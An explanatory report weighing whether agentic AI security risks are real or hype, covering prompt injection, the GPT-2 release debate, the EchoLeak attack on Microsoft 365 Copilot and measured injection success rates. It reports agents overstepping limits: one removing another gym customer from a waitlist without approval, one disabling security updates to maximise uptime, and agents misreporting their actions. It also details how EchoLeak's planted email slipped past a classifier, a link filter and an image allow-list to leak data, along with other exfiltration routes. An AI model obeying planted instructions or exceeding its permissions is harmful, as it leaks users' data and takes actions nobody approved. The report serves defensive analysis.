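# Are the security risks of giving language models tools and autonomy real, or hype?

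## What the dispute is about

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text and that continues whatever text it receives. Language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A chatbot by itself only produces words, and a person decides what to do with them. In 2023 a few open-source projects, including AutoGPT and BabyAGI, connected language models to web browsers and other software so that users could hand over whole tasks. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) describes these early systems as proofs of concept that got stuck far more often than they finished. Companies now sell their successors to the public. According to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), a guide by six government cyber security agencies, such systems increasingly operate in critical infrastructure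 and defence as well.

Some people think that competition pushes companies to give models more and more power, and that somebody will get badly hurt. Others think the claims of danger are advertising, and some of them add that a really powerful AI would never be put on sale. Much of the disagreement is about how these systems work.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks a language model to "find the printer's invoice and pay it." The model cannot open a mailbox or move money by itself, so the owner's software offers it tools, which are outside functions it can call. In this case, the tools are a mailbox search, a file reader and a payment function. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Function calling*, includes looking up a customer's account and issuing refunds among its examples. Along with the owner's request, the model receives text that gives each tool's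 name, a description and a list of the values it needs.

The request then goes round a loop.

1. The program sends the model the owner's request and the descriptions of the tools.
2. The model writes a tool call: a short piece of structured text that names the mailbox search and gives "invoice" as the search word.
3. The program runs the search and adds the results to the conversation as text.
4. The model continues this longer text with a call to open an attachment. The program opens it and adds the contents, which include a sum and a bank account number.
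5. The model writes a call to the payment function with that sum and that account number. The program makes the payment and adds the bank's confirmation.
6. The model writes an ordinary sentence telling the owner about the payment. It contains no tool call, so the program stops.

The model only produces text, and the surrounding program does everything else. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." A programmer can therefore add a safety check between the call and the payment, such as a spending limit or a question to the owner. The customer's own program can't always check each step, however. Anthropic runs web searches on its own servers, and the model may search and read results several times, up to a set limit, before the customer's program receives anything.

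An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop, using the results to choose what to do next. The word had a bad reputation for years. Willison (2025) reports in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that he collected 211 definitions from other people before settling on tools in a loop with a goal. He noted elsewhere that OpenAI's press material defined an agent more loosely, as a system that does work independently on the user's behalf.

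Agents can be more or less independent, and their autonomy is separate from their permissions. Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person approving each step. Permissions are the data it may read and the actions its accounts allow it to take. An agent that looks up the weather all night unattended has a lot of autonomy but almost no permissions. If an agent can access a firm's bank account but must ask before every transfer, it has extensive permissions and little autonomy. The cases that worry security people tend to involve a lot of both.

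### What changes for security

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) gives three reasons why a payment agent is a different security problem from a chatbot that drafts letters, and the invoice illustrates all three.

The agent acts with somebody's authority. The bank sees a transfer from the firm, and the firm loses the money if it goes to the wrong account. The agent also keeps state. What happened at one step stays in the conversation and shapes the next, so a sentence from the search results is still there when the model writes the payment call. The agent also reads text that strangers wrote, such as invoices, which anybody can email to the firm.

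When a model has tools and autonomy, a stranger can send a forged invoice containing a line that tells it to pay a different account. The owner's request and the stranger's line both reach the model as text in one conversation, and the model may obey the stranger as if the owner had written the line. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider the resulting pattern the most dangerous one in agents. It is known as the confused deputy, in which a party with real authority uses it on behalf of somebody who has none. In a chatbot without tools, the same line would at worst produce a bad summary.

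How bad the outcome can get depends largely on permissions. In their guide, published on 1 May (CISA, 2026), the six agencies say that an agent's privileges directly determine the risk it can introduce. In their example, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews that access only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted account did everything. The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often such attacks happen. It does show that an attacker can exploit an over-trusted agent even if the underlying model isn't very clever.

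The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. An invoice agent with unrestricted access to a bank account would violate both recommendations.

### Three routes to harm

An outsider may manipulate the agent, as with the forged invoice. The owner may use it to attack other people. Or the agent may exceed its instructions without anyone pushing it to. These risks can be called manipulation, misuse and overreach.

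Officials and researchers make similar distinctions. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the American standards institute NIST separates attacks on agents from cases where an uncompromised model itself threatens security, and it excludes the use of agents for cyberattacks. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, divide the subject into threats to agents and what agents can do for attackers and defenders.

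The distinction matters because a remedy for one risk may do nothing for another. Narrow permissions limit what a manipulated agent can do. They help little against misuse, because a criminal sets his own agent's permissions, so the developer has to notice him or the victim has to keep him out. Overreach is harder to classify, because the user gets a version of what he asked for. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime switches off security updates because they require restarts.

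A small real case came up in August 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) put out a notice about an AI assistant that, according to ABC News, had booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an excerpt in which the user, who was fourth in the queue, asked whether the agent could move him to the top, but the agent came up with the method.

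### Four claims, and which of them fit together

Stripped down, the dispute is about four claims:

1. Pressure to deploy leads developers to give models more power.
2. That power makes the models dangerous.
3. The danger is mostly marketing.
4. Genuine AI would be contained, so whatever is on sale cannot be it.

"Genuine AI" in the last of these means a system with general ability at or above human level. "Contained" means the developer keeps it inside its own systems, with no public access and no uncontrolled route to the internet.

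One can consistently hold claims from both halves of the list, though people often assign the first pair to the worried and the second to the sceptics. Developers do advertise autonomy. Toner and colleagues note that Microsoft promised tools with "more autonomy and less human intervention" at its developer conference in May 2024, and that Google showed an agent that would return a pair of shoes. But one can accept that competition drives such offers and still expect little harm from them.

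The claim that the danger is marketing can mean two things, and people often switch between them when they argue. The narrow claim is that companies exaggerate how capable their models are, and that frightening stories about those models are part of the exaggeration. The broad claim is that the products are not seriously dangerous at all. Only the broad claim contradicts the view that power makes models dangerous, because a product can be both oversold and unsafe.

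Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. It will finish a ten-step task without error about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). If the agent only writes text, the other 40% of attempts waste someone's time. If it has permission to act, some of them will end in payments to the wrong firm or deleted files. At their 2024 workshop, Toner and colleagues asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular Washington library. It reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch, which was harmless only because the task was a library reservation.

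The gym case is more awkward for both sides. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* points out that marketing for agents nearly always uses booking things as its main example. The agent was therefore doing an advertised task, though it did it badly from the point of view of the other people in the queue. A clumsy agent would have failed to move its user up the list, but this one found that the booking system lacked a basic check. A product with permissions can cause harm through either incompetence or competence, and better models may fix the first problem while making the second worse.

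Even if no company would sell genuine AI, the systems on sale could still empty a bank account. They would fall short of human-level generality, but no step in the invoice example requires a humanlike mind. The containment claim, even if sound, therefore addresses only fears about superhuman machines. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim about commercial pressure, because anyone who holds both must explain why companies that cannot resist selling a risky weak model would resist selling a strong one.

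### Two kinds of hype, and the risk a model adds

Hype here means a claim stronger than its evidence, and it comes in two kinds. The more familiar kind exaggerates usefulness. Willison wrote in September 2025 that agents as replacements for human staff remained "science fiction", partly because software cannot take responsibility for what it does. This is one programmer's judgement, but he builds with these tools and was objecting to how businesspeople talk about them.

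The other kind of hype is about danger. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for it, and the presenter of Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* described talk of technological ruin as "what people tell you when they're selling something". A clear example comes from outside AI. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint about Meta. The company tells investors that its technology is very good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns the public about irresistible mind control is repeating Meta's sales pitch.

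A company can profit from warnings about its own product, which is a fair reason to distrust them. But the warnings may still be true, and checking them requires evidence beyond the company's motives. The claim that they are all advertising also needs evidence.

Even a real danger may be an old one. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools, or, as a subtraction:

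marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it

In a hypothetical firm, clerks pay 3 forged invoices in every 10,000 and an agent pays 5. The agent's marginal risk is 2 in 10,000, so the full figure of 5 overstates the risk it adds. If the agent paid only 1, its marginal risk would be negative. The result also depends on the choice of baseline. The six agencies suggest that organisations consider other ways of dealing with repetitive work, including dropping a low-value process altogether, and the agent looks worse when compared with dropping the process.

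NIST draws a related but different distinction. It sets aside risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in how software checks who is logging in, and asks about the novel ones. The gym's missing check was a flaw of the shared kind, and a person with some technical skill could have exploited it by hand. But the agent found and exploited it for a man who only wanted to get into a class. An old flaw can carry a new marginal risk if many more people can now exploit it, perhaps without meaning to.

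### Four questions for every case

Most of this dispute has to be settled by examining particular incidents and announcements, which are easy to misread. The same four questions help with each, from a model that its developer withheld in 2019 to a break-in by test agents in 2026. What did people claim? What tools, autonomy and permissions did the model have? What does the independent evidence show, meaning evidence from people who neither sell the system nor rely on its account of itself? What harm followed?

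In the gym case, Engadget's headline was that an agent had reportedly hacked a booking system. The agent's power came only from the user's request and a booking system that, by the agent's account, let anyone cancel anyone else's reservation. There is little independent evidence. The Australian notice relies on the ABC story, and the most telling detail in Schneier's excerpt is the agent's own message that it had tested the cancellation on the person in first place and "it actually went through". Agents sometimes misreport what they have done, so it would help to see the gym's logs. The harm was that one stranger lost a place in a queue.

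## GPT-2, 2019: a model withheld and then released

People who see warnings about AI danger as marketing often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI refused to publish the full version for fear of misuse, then published it nine months later. When Anthropic withheld a model for its hacking ability in 2026, the AI critic Gary Marcus complained in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that "this routine is not even new" and pointed to 2019. The implied argument is that the companies raised a false alarm then and are raising another now. This argument has some merit, but it is weaker than it looks.

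### Four sizes in nine months

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word by training on the text of 8 million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given a sentence or two, it could write a roughly coherent page. The best-known sample was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. But OpenAI's announcement of 14 February, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Even on familiar topics such as Brexit, only about half of its samples were reasonable.

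OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages (which trick people into giving away passwords or money). OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could rebuild the model, and hoped only to give people more time to discuss it.

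In May OpenAI began to call its approach a staged release, meaning that it would publish weaker versions first and stronger ones later.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection |
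| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | A six-month report and a template contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so older articles use those figures.)

### A danger made of text

GPT-2 had no tools or autonomy. It could not send an email, open a file or look anything up, so an attacker had no access to hijack and the model had no task in which it could exceed its instructions. The remaining risk was that people would misuse it.

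Misuse also required someone to run the model and publish its output, and someone else to believe it. Hobbyists did connect GPT-2 to bots on Reddit and Discord, according to OpenAI's full report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). But even the largest version could not reliably produce convincing template messages without considerable human supervision.

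The invoice agent, by contrast, can do damage without anyone reading its output. So even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, we can learn very little about agents from it. The same would be true if it had flooded the internet with fake news, since that would have shown what people do with text that is easy to generate. The case is mainly evidence about how developers and the press handle a warning.

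### What OpenAI and its partners found

Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible abusers into three tiers: people with few skills, people who could program moderately well, and well-funded professional groups such as those working for states. OpenAI watched public websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation or hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse. The people discussing it understood little about machine learning. OpenAI believed that press coverage of its announcement had started the discussion, which had declined by mid-May.

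By November, some people had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had still seen nobody writing the code to do it. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the post that accompanied the full model, reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but added that the company could not be aware of every threat. This limitation matters most for the professional groups, who had the means to misuse the model and would not have planned it on a public forum.

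OpenAI also gave outside researchers early access. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's news stories on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. In an earlier test, which OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, but a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writings and got usable propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

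These studies support half of the original worry. The model could write text that fooled people, but nobody observed anyone using it for that purpose.

The outside studies are stronger evidence than OpenAI's own monitoring, although OpenAI chose who took part. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), an academic report, proposed that a neutral board pick the early testers of such models. Testers who depend on the developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results.

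### The row over publicity and openness

Many specialists were unimpressed. In *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, Zachary Lipton (2019) granted that the work was good but called it "science-as-usual", an advance that any of dozens of laboratories might have produced within a month or two. He had worried about fake text since 2015, when he trained networks to fabricate product reviews, but he objected that OpenAI had mixed a thin discussion of danger with public relations.

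The publicity annoyed people more than the secrecy did. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* recounts that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance on condition that they all publish at the same time. The researcher Matt Gardner protested that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had. Another researcher, Mark Riedl, called the affair a "win-win-win for OpenAI" in a tweet that Packt Hub reproduced, because the work was good, secrecy made it look even better, and the company got to talk about saving the world.

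Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI intern, was friendlier to the company but took the accusation seriously in *OpenAI's GPT-2*. OpenAI was then a non-profit, and publicity probably brought in donations. Outsiders could not rule out that this was the main motive. Lowe believed OpenAI's account because he knew some of the people, which was a reasonable basis for his own trust but gave others little reason to share it. He also argued that the issue deserved attention even if OpenAI had raised it out of greed.

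In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Zhang (2019) argued for publishing the model by dividing dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. Knowing about a virus doesn't protect anybody from it, but people who know about Photoshop are warier of photographs. Zhang therefore held that the defence against a deceptive technology is to let everybody see what it can do, though he would have accepted a short delay in publication with a fixed end date.

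Zelikman (2019), in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, answered that text is a harder case than pictures. People communicate mostly in words, and many fake commenters can make an unpopular view look popular even if no single comment is impressive. If readers responded by doubting every anonymous comment, they would lose much of what makes online forums useful. He conceded that someone would probably rebuild the model within months.

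OpenAI's main reply was that it was practising. Jack Clark, then its policy director, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. None existed, so OpenAI was producing one. This also explains why it kept to its schedule in the autumn, after others had published larger models. On this view, it hardly matters whether GPT-2 was dangerous. But this kind of practice works better if people know it is practice, and many readers in February thought the danger was real.

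The practice had mixed results. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI and the company Hugging Face were similarly cautious with their own models that year. In 2022 Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, tried to offer access through its own servers before publishing the model. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked the model after 12 days.

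### Did OpenAI cry wolf?

The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from the press and does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. Wired ran a similar headline in February 2019, and The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still attributes those words to OpenAI. OpenAI told The Next Web that it had not known the model to be dangerous and had only been unsure that it was safe. The company may well have enjoyed the headlines, but any assessment of its forecast has to use what it wrote.

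That forecast was vague. OpenAI listed misuses it could imagine but gave no probabilities or dates. In OpenAI's later account, Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from less skilled abusers was "not as immediate as we previously thought". OpenAI's monitoring covered the months before the full model came out, so it could not show what would follow the release. The best evidence comes from the 774-million-parameter version, whose output readers found almost as credible as the full model's. That version had been public for eleven weeks before the full release, without visible abuse. On balance, the alarm was overdone, at least for 2019.

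Whether the precaution was reasonable is a separate question, because OpenAI had to decide before it knew the outcome. Jeremy Howard considered the decision a day after the announcement in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). He estimated that another group could train such a model in a month for about $50,000 of rented computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Withholding the model would therefore give people at least a couple of months of warning. It would also keep the model from small organisations but do little to stop a foreign government, which could easily find $100,000. Howard thought releasing and withholding the model were both bad options, and he declined to choose between them.

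The delay was longer than he or Lipton expected. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, but the first comparable public copy, by two researchers from Brown University, appeared only that month. This was partly because others held back too. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained his own version and decided against publishing it after talking to researchers.

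OpenAI got less out of the extra time than it had hoped. Its detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company did not consider enough to rely on alone. Vanya Cohen, one of the two from Brown, argued that secrecy had slowed detection research, since large models were the best tools for spotting their own output. Still, nine months is a short delay when nobody knows what a new system will do, and OpenAI could release the model at any time but could never take it back once published. Holding GPT-2 back was defensible for those reasons, though briefing the press before other researchers could test the model was much less so.

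A quiet outcome is also weak evidence about whether a warning was honest. Suppose a reader in 2019 thought OpenAI was equally likely to be a careful laboratory that issues a warning whenever it sees a 5% chance of serious misuse, or a cynical one that issues warnings about harmless models to get attention. The careful laboratory would see no serious misuse 95% of the time and the cynical one every time, so after a quiet outcome the probability that OpenAI is careful falls from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 1), or about 49%. If the careful laboratory issued warnings only at a 90% chance of harm, the same outcome would cut the probability to 0.10/(0.10 + 1), or about 9%. These numbers are invented, but "not sure" sounds much more like a warning issued at 5% than one issued at 90%. This defense of OpenAI is limited, because a warning issued at such a low chance of harm is also weak evidence of danger.

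The sceptics have one good point when they apply the GPT-2 episode to later systems, which is that some of the people are the same. Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's research director in 2019 and now runs Anthropic, insisted then that the world needed time to prepare, according to Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?*. Ingram's *Anthropic's new Mythos model* compares the companies, which are also selling shares, to the boy who cried wolf. After 2019, it is fair to trust such a person's unsupported word a little less and to ask for evidence that outsiders can check.

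The boy who cried wolf is a poor comparison because he raised the same alarm repeatedly. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that no major developer had withheld a model as too dangerous between GPT-2 and 2026, so there is only one earlier case to judge by. The alarm is also different this time. OpenAI was concerned about what people might do with convincing prose, and nobody could test that in advance. If the claim is that a model can break into computers, other programmers can check it by looking at the flaws the model found and trying the attacks themselves.

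## EchoLeak, 2025: instructions hidden in an email

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could extract private data from Copilot by sending a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Aim could demonstrate the danger, which OpenAI couldn't do with GPT-2, and Microsoft changed its product in response.

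EchoLeak was a prompt injection attack, like the forged invoice. The flaw can no longer be exploited, and the people who found it have published the route the data took.

### From the inbox to a stranger's server

When an employee asks Copilot a question, a search program finds relevant passages and gives them to the language model along with the question. Programmers call this retrieval-augmented generation. According to Aim's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the search covered the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history. Copilot had wide permission to read but very little autonomy, and it could not send an email by itself.

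The attack went as follows.

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message looks like office business and contains instructions.
2. Later the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question. The search program picks out the attacker's email as relevant. Aim had made this likely by covering many everyday office topics in one long message.
3. The model receives the question, some confidential passages and the stranger's email as one text. It follows the instructions in the email.
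4. The model writes an answer that includes a link to a picture. The picture's web address contains the most sensitive information the model had in front of it.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the picture, as browsers do automatically, and so sends the address, secret included, on its way to the attacker's server.

The employee clicks on nothing and sees at most a broken image. The planted text also includes an instruction not to mention the email, so the answer doesn't reveal the source of the attack (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*).

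Microsoft had prepared for such attacks, and Aim had to get past three defences. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injections, but Aim addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let them through. A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but missed links written in a less common format. A browser rule blocked images from addresses not on an approved list. One approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other web pages on request, and this service passed the data on.

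The link filter and the approved list failed in ways that web programmers have known about for years, and Microsoft could repair both. The classifier's task was harder, because most emails that ask the reader to gather information are legitimate.

### A critical score and no known victims

The public entry for the flaw, numbered CVE-2025-32711, gives two severity scores on a scale from 0 to 10 (GCVE, 2025). Microsoft scored it 9.3, which counts as critical, and NIST's vulnerability database scored it 7.5, which counts as high. Both rated the possible loss of confidential data as high. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft also assumed that the damage could spread beyond the faulty component and that an attacker might tamper with some data.

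Microsoft installed the fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to do anything. It disclosed the flaw on 11 June, the same day Aim did. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack. Three days after the disclosure, the American agency CISA also recorded no exploitation.

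Microsoft has an interest in saying that no one was harmed, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. But Aim had a strong commercial reason to point to a victim, and it didn't know of any either.

Aim's publicity overstated the attack in places. Ravia described a "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity. In security, integrity means that nobody has altered the data, and EchoLeak copied data without altering it. Microsoft rated the effect on integrity as low, and NIST rated it as none. The same article promotes Aim's product for blocking such attacks.

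Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a commercial AI system, but Willison (2025) described it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The novelty was that the victim didn't have to click on a link. This difference is significant because much of ordinary security training consists of telling staff not to click on things.

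### Why the model obeys a stranger

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The employee's question, the company's documents and the attacker's email are all in that sequence. A programmer can add labels that mark the email as untrusted, but the labels are also tokens. Training can make a model more likely to treat the email as untrusted, but it can't guarantee that the model will.

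Programmers solved a problem in older software that looks very similar, called SQL injection. Many websites store their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a careless programmer builds a command by pasting a visitor's name into "find the customer called ...", a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name and make the database run a command of their own.

The remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database parses the command before it fills in the blank, so it treats the visitor's text only as a name, whatever the text contains.

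Language models have no such blank. A database treats instructions and data as different kinds of thing, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that people who know web security therefore draw the wrong lesson from comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, so he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

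Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, named it after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted text. David C agrees that this mixing is the cause. The name is misleading only if it leads people to expect that the fix for SQL injection will also work for prompt injection.

The invoice agent also can't ignore everything a stranger writes, because it needs the sum and the account number from the invoice. It has to accept "pay this account" and be suspicious of "we have changed banks, pay this account instead", although honest suppliers do sometimes change banks. Human clerks get this wrong too. Parameterised queries avoid the problem because a customer's name should never change the command.

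People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules. In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Willison (2025) complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection because they don't much care whether a chatbot embarrasses the company that made it.

SQL injection took a long time to go away, even though a clean fix was available. Researchers described it in the 1990s, and David C says it peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on SQL without protecting themselves. He fears that companies are now adding language models to their software with the same lack of protection.

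### Three ingredients of a theft

Under Willison's "lethal trifecta" test, prompt injection can lead to data theft if an agent can read private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. EchoLeak relied on all three, so removing any one would have stopped it.

| Ingredient | In EchoLeak | Without it | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | The employee's emails and files | The model may obey, but has nothing worth stealing | Answers about the company's own business |
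| Untrusted content | The attacker's email | The instructions never reach the model | Help with any message from outside |
| A way to send data out | The picture's web address | The secret stays in the employee's chat window | Outside pictures, links and some web access |

Microsoft's fixes reportedly included an option to stop Copilot from reading messages from outside the organization. Reddy and Gujral note that this restriction may cause an assistant to miss relevant information. A sales department, for example, would get little use from an assistant that can't read customers' emails.

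Willison therefore recommends blocking the ways data can be sent out, which usually inconveniences the user least. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that it began to offer widely in June 2026. The setting limits the network requests that could transfer private data. ChatGPT may still read a planted instruction and give a wrong answer as a result, but the attacker has a much harder time collecting any data.

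It is surprisingly difficult to find every way out. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, has collected examples from several companies:

- Salesforce's agent could load pictures only from approved addresses, but the registration of one of those addresses had expired. The researchers bought it.
- Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could contact Anthropic's own servers. In January 2026 researchers showed that a planted instruction could make it upload a user's files there, into an attacker's account.
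- Claude's chat service would not visit a web address that the model had made up, but it would follow links on a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out its user's name, home city and employer by choosing which links to follow. Anthropic had closed this route by July 2026.

In each case the developer had thought about theft and put up a barrier, and a legitimate feature led round it.

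The trifecta also covers only data theft. A forged invoice can divert a payment without any secret leaving the firm, and an agent with permission to delete files can delete them without contacting anyone. Limiting those harms means restricting the agent's permission to take actions such as making payments or deleting files.

### What repeated attempts do to a small risk

Suppose a defence stops 99% of attacks. That sounds good, but sending another email costs the attacker almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

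1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, after one hundred attempts and about 95% after three hundred. This is why Willison calls 99% a failing grade in application security. A component that fails once in a hundred uses may be tolerable if the failures are accidents, but an attacker looks for ways to make it fail.

The formula is useful as a warning, but it overestimates the risk from repeated attacks because real attempts are not independent. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, 4.7% of the time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the success rate rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred, compared with the 38% and 99% that the formula predicts.

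The likely reason is that some targets are more vulnerable than others. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time against one in ten targets and never against the rest. The average success rate is then 1%. After a hundred attempts on each target, the attacker has broken into nearly all the vulnerable ones and none of the others, which is about 10% of all targets rather than 63%.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. If he can see why one failed, he can improve the next, which raises p. Many customers use the same model behind the same filters, so an email that works on one will probably work on others.

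Suppose an attacker sends one email to 1,000 firms, with a 1% chance of success at each. If the outcomes are independent, about ten firms lose data. If success depends entirely on whether one shared filter recognises the email, there is a 99% chance that no firm loses data and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten firms in both cases, but a breach of all 1,000 would be more likely to make the news.

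David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right, and each try gives the defender another chance to notice.

### Measured success rates

The most detailed figures for 2026 come from Anthropic, which sells the models. In July, it published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Opus 5. The card includes a benchmark that Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several developers. The benchmark's 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks come from a public competition in which people tried to hijack leading models.

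Single attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rates were 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and other companies' models as offered to the public, so any safeguards already in place would have helped its competitors.

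A fixed list of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers change their methods when something fails. Anthropic therefore also reports tests against attackers who had refined their methods. In the table below, the percentage is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the number after it is how many scenarios had at least one successful attempt. All figures are for models with extended reasoning on.

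| Task | Scenarios × attempts at each | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40 × 200 | 7.03%; 23 | 0.56%; 13 | 0.18%; 4 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 14 × 200 | 7.14%; 7 | 0.54%; 1 | 0.25%; 1 |
| Browsing the web | 129 × 10 | 31.5%; 81 | 3.70%; 11 | 0%; 0 |

The safeguards for coding and screen control are probes that inspect incoming text for planted instructions. For browsing, Anthropic added a second program that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both checks. Anthropic calls this combination auto mode.

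These results also show that some scenarios are easier to attack than others. In the screen-control test without safeguards, about 15 of the 2,800 attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same scenario. In the coding test, the formula predicts successes in about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but attacks succeeded in 13.

Claude models became much better at resisting attacks during 2026. In February, VentureBeat reported that an attacker given 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 while it controlled a screen succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The corresponding result for Opus 5 is one scenario in 14, or about 7%, although the attacks may not have been identical.

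A good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Without safeguards, 29.7% of the browser attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 did better on the Gray Swan benchmark, at 2.6% after 15 attempts compared with 5.9% for Sonnet 5, so a company choosing a model for its browser agent would learn little from that benchmark alone.

The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is based on the zero in the table's last row. A test of 129 scenarios is weak evidence for that claim. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of all possible attacks, about 2.3% of such scenarios could still be breakable, at the usual 95% confidence level (0.977^129 ≈ 0.05). They are not a random sample, because nobody can sample attacks that haven't been invented yet. The same article notes that OpenAI conceded in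 December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

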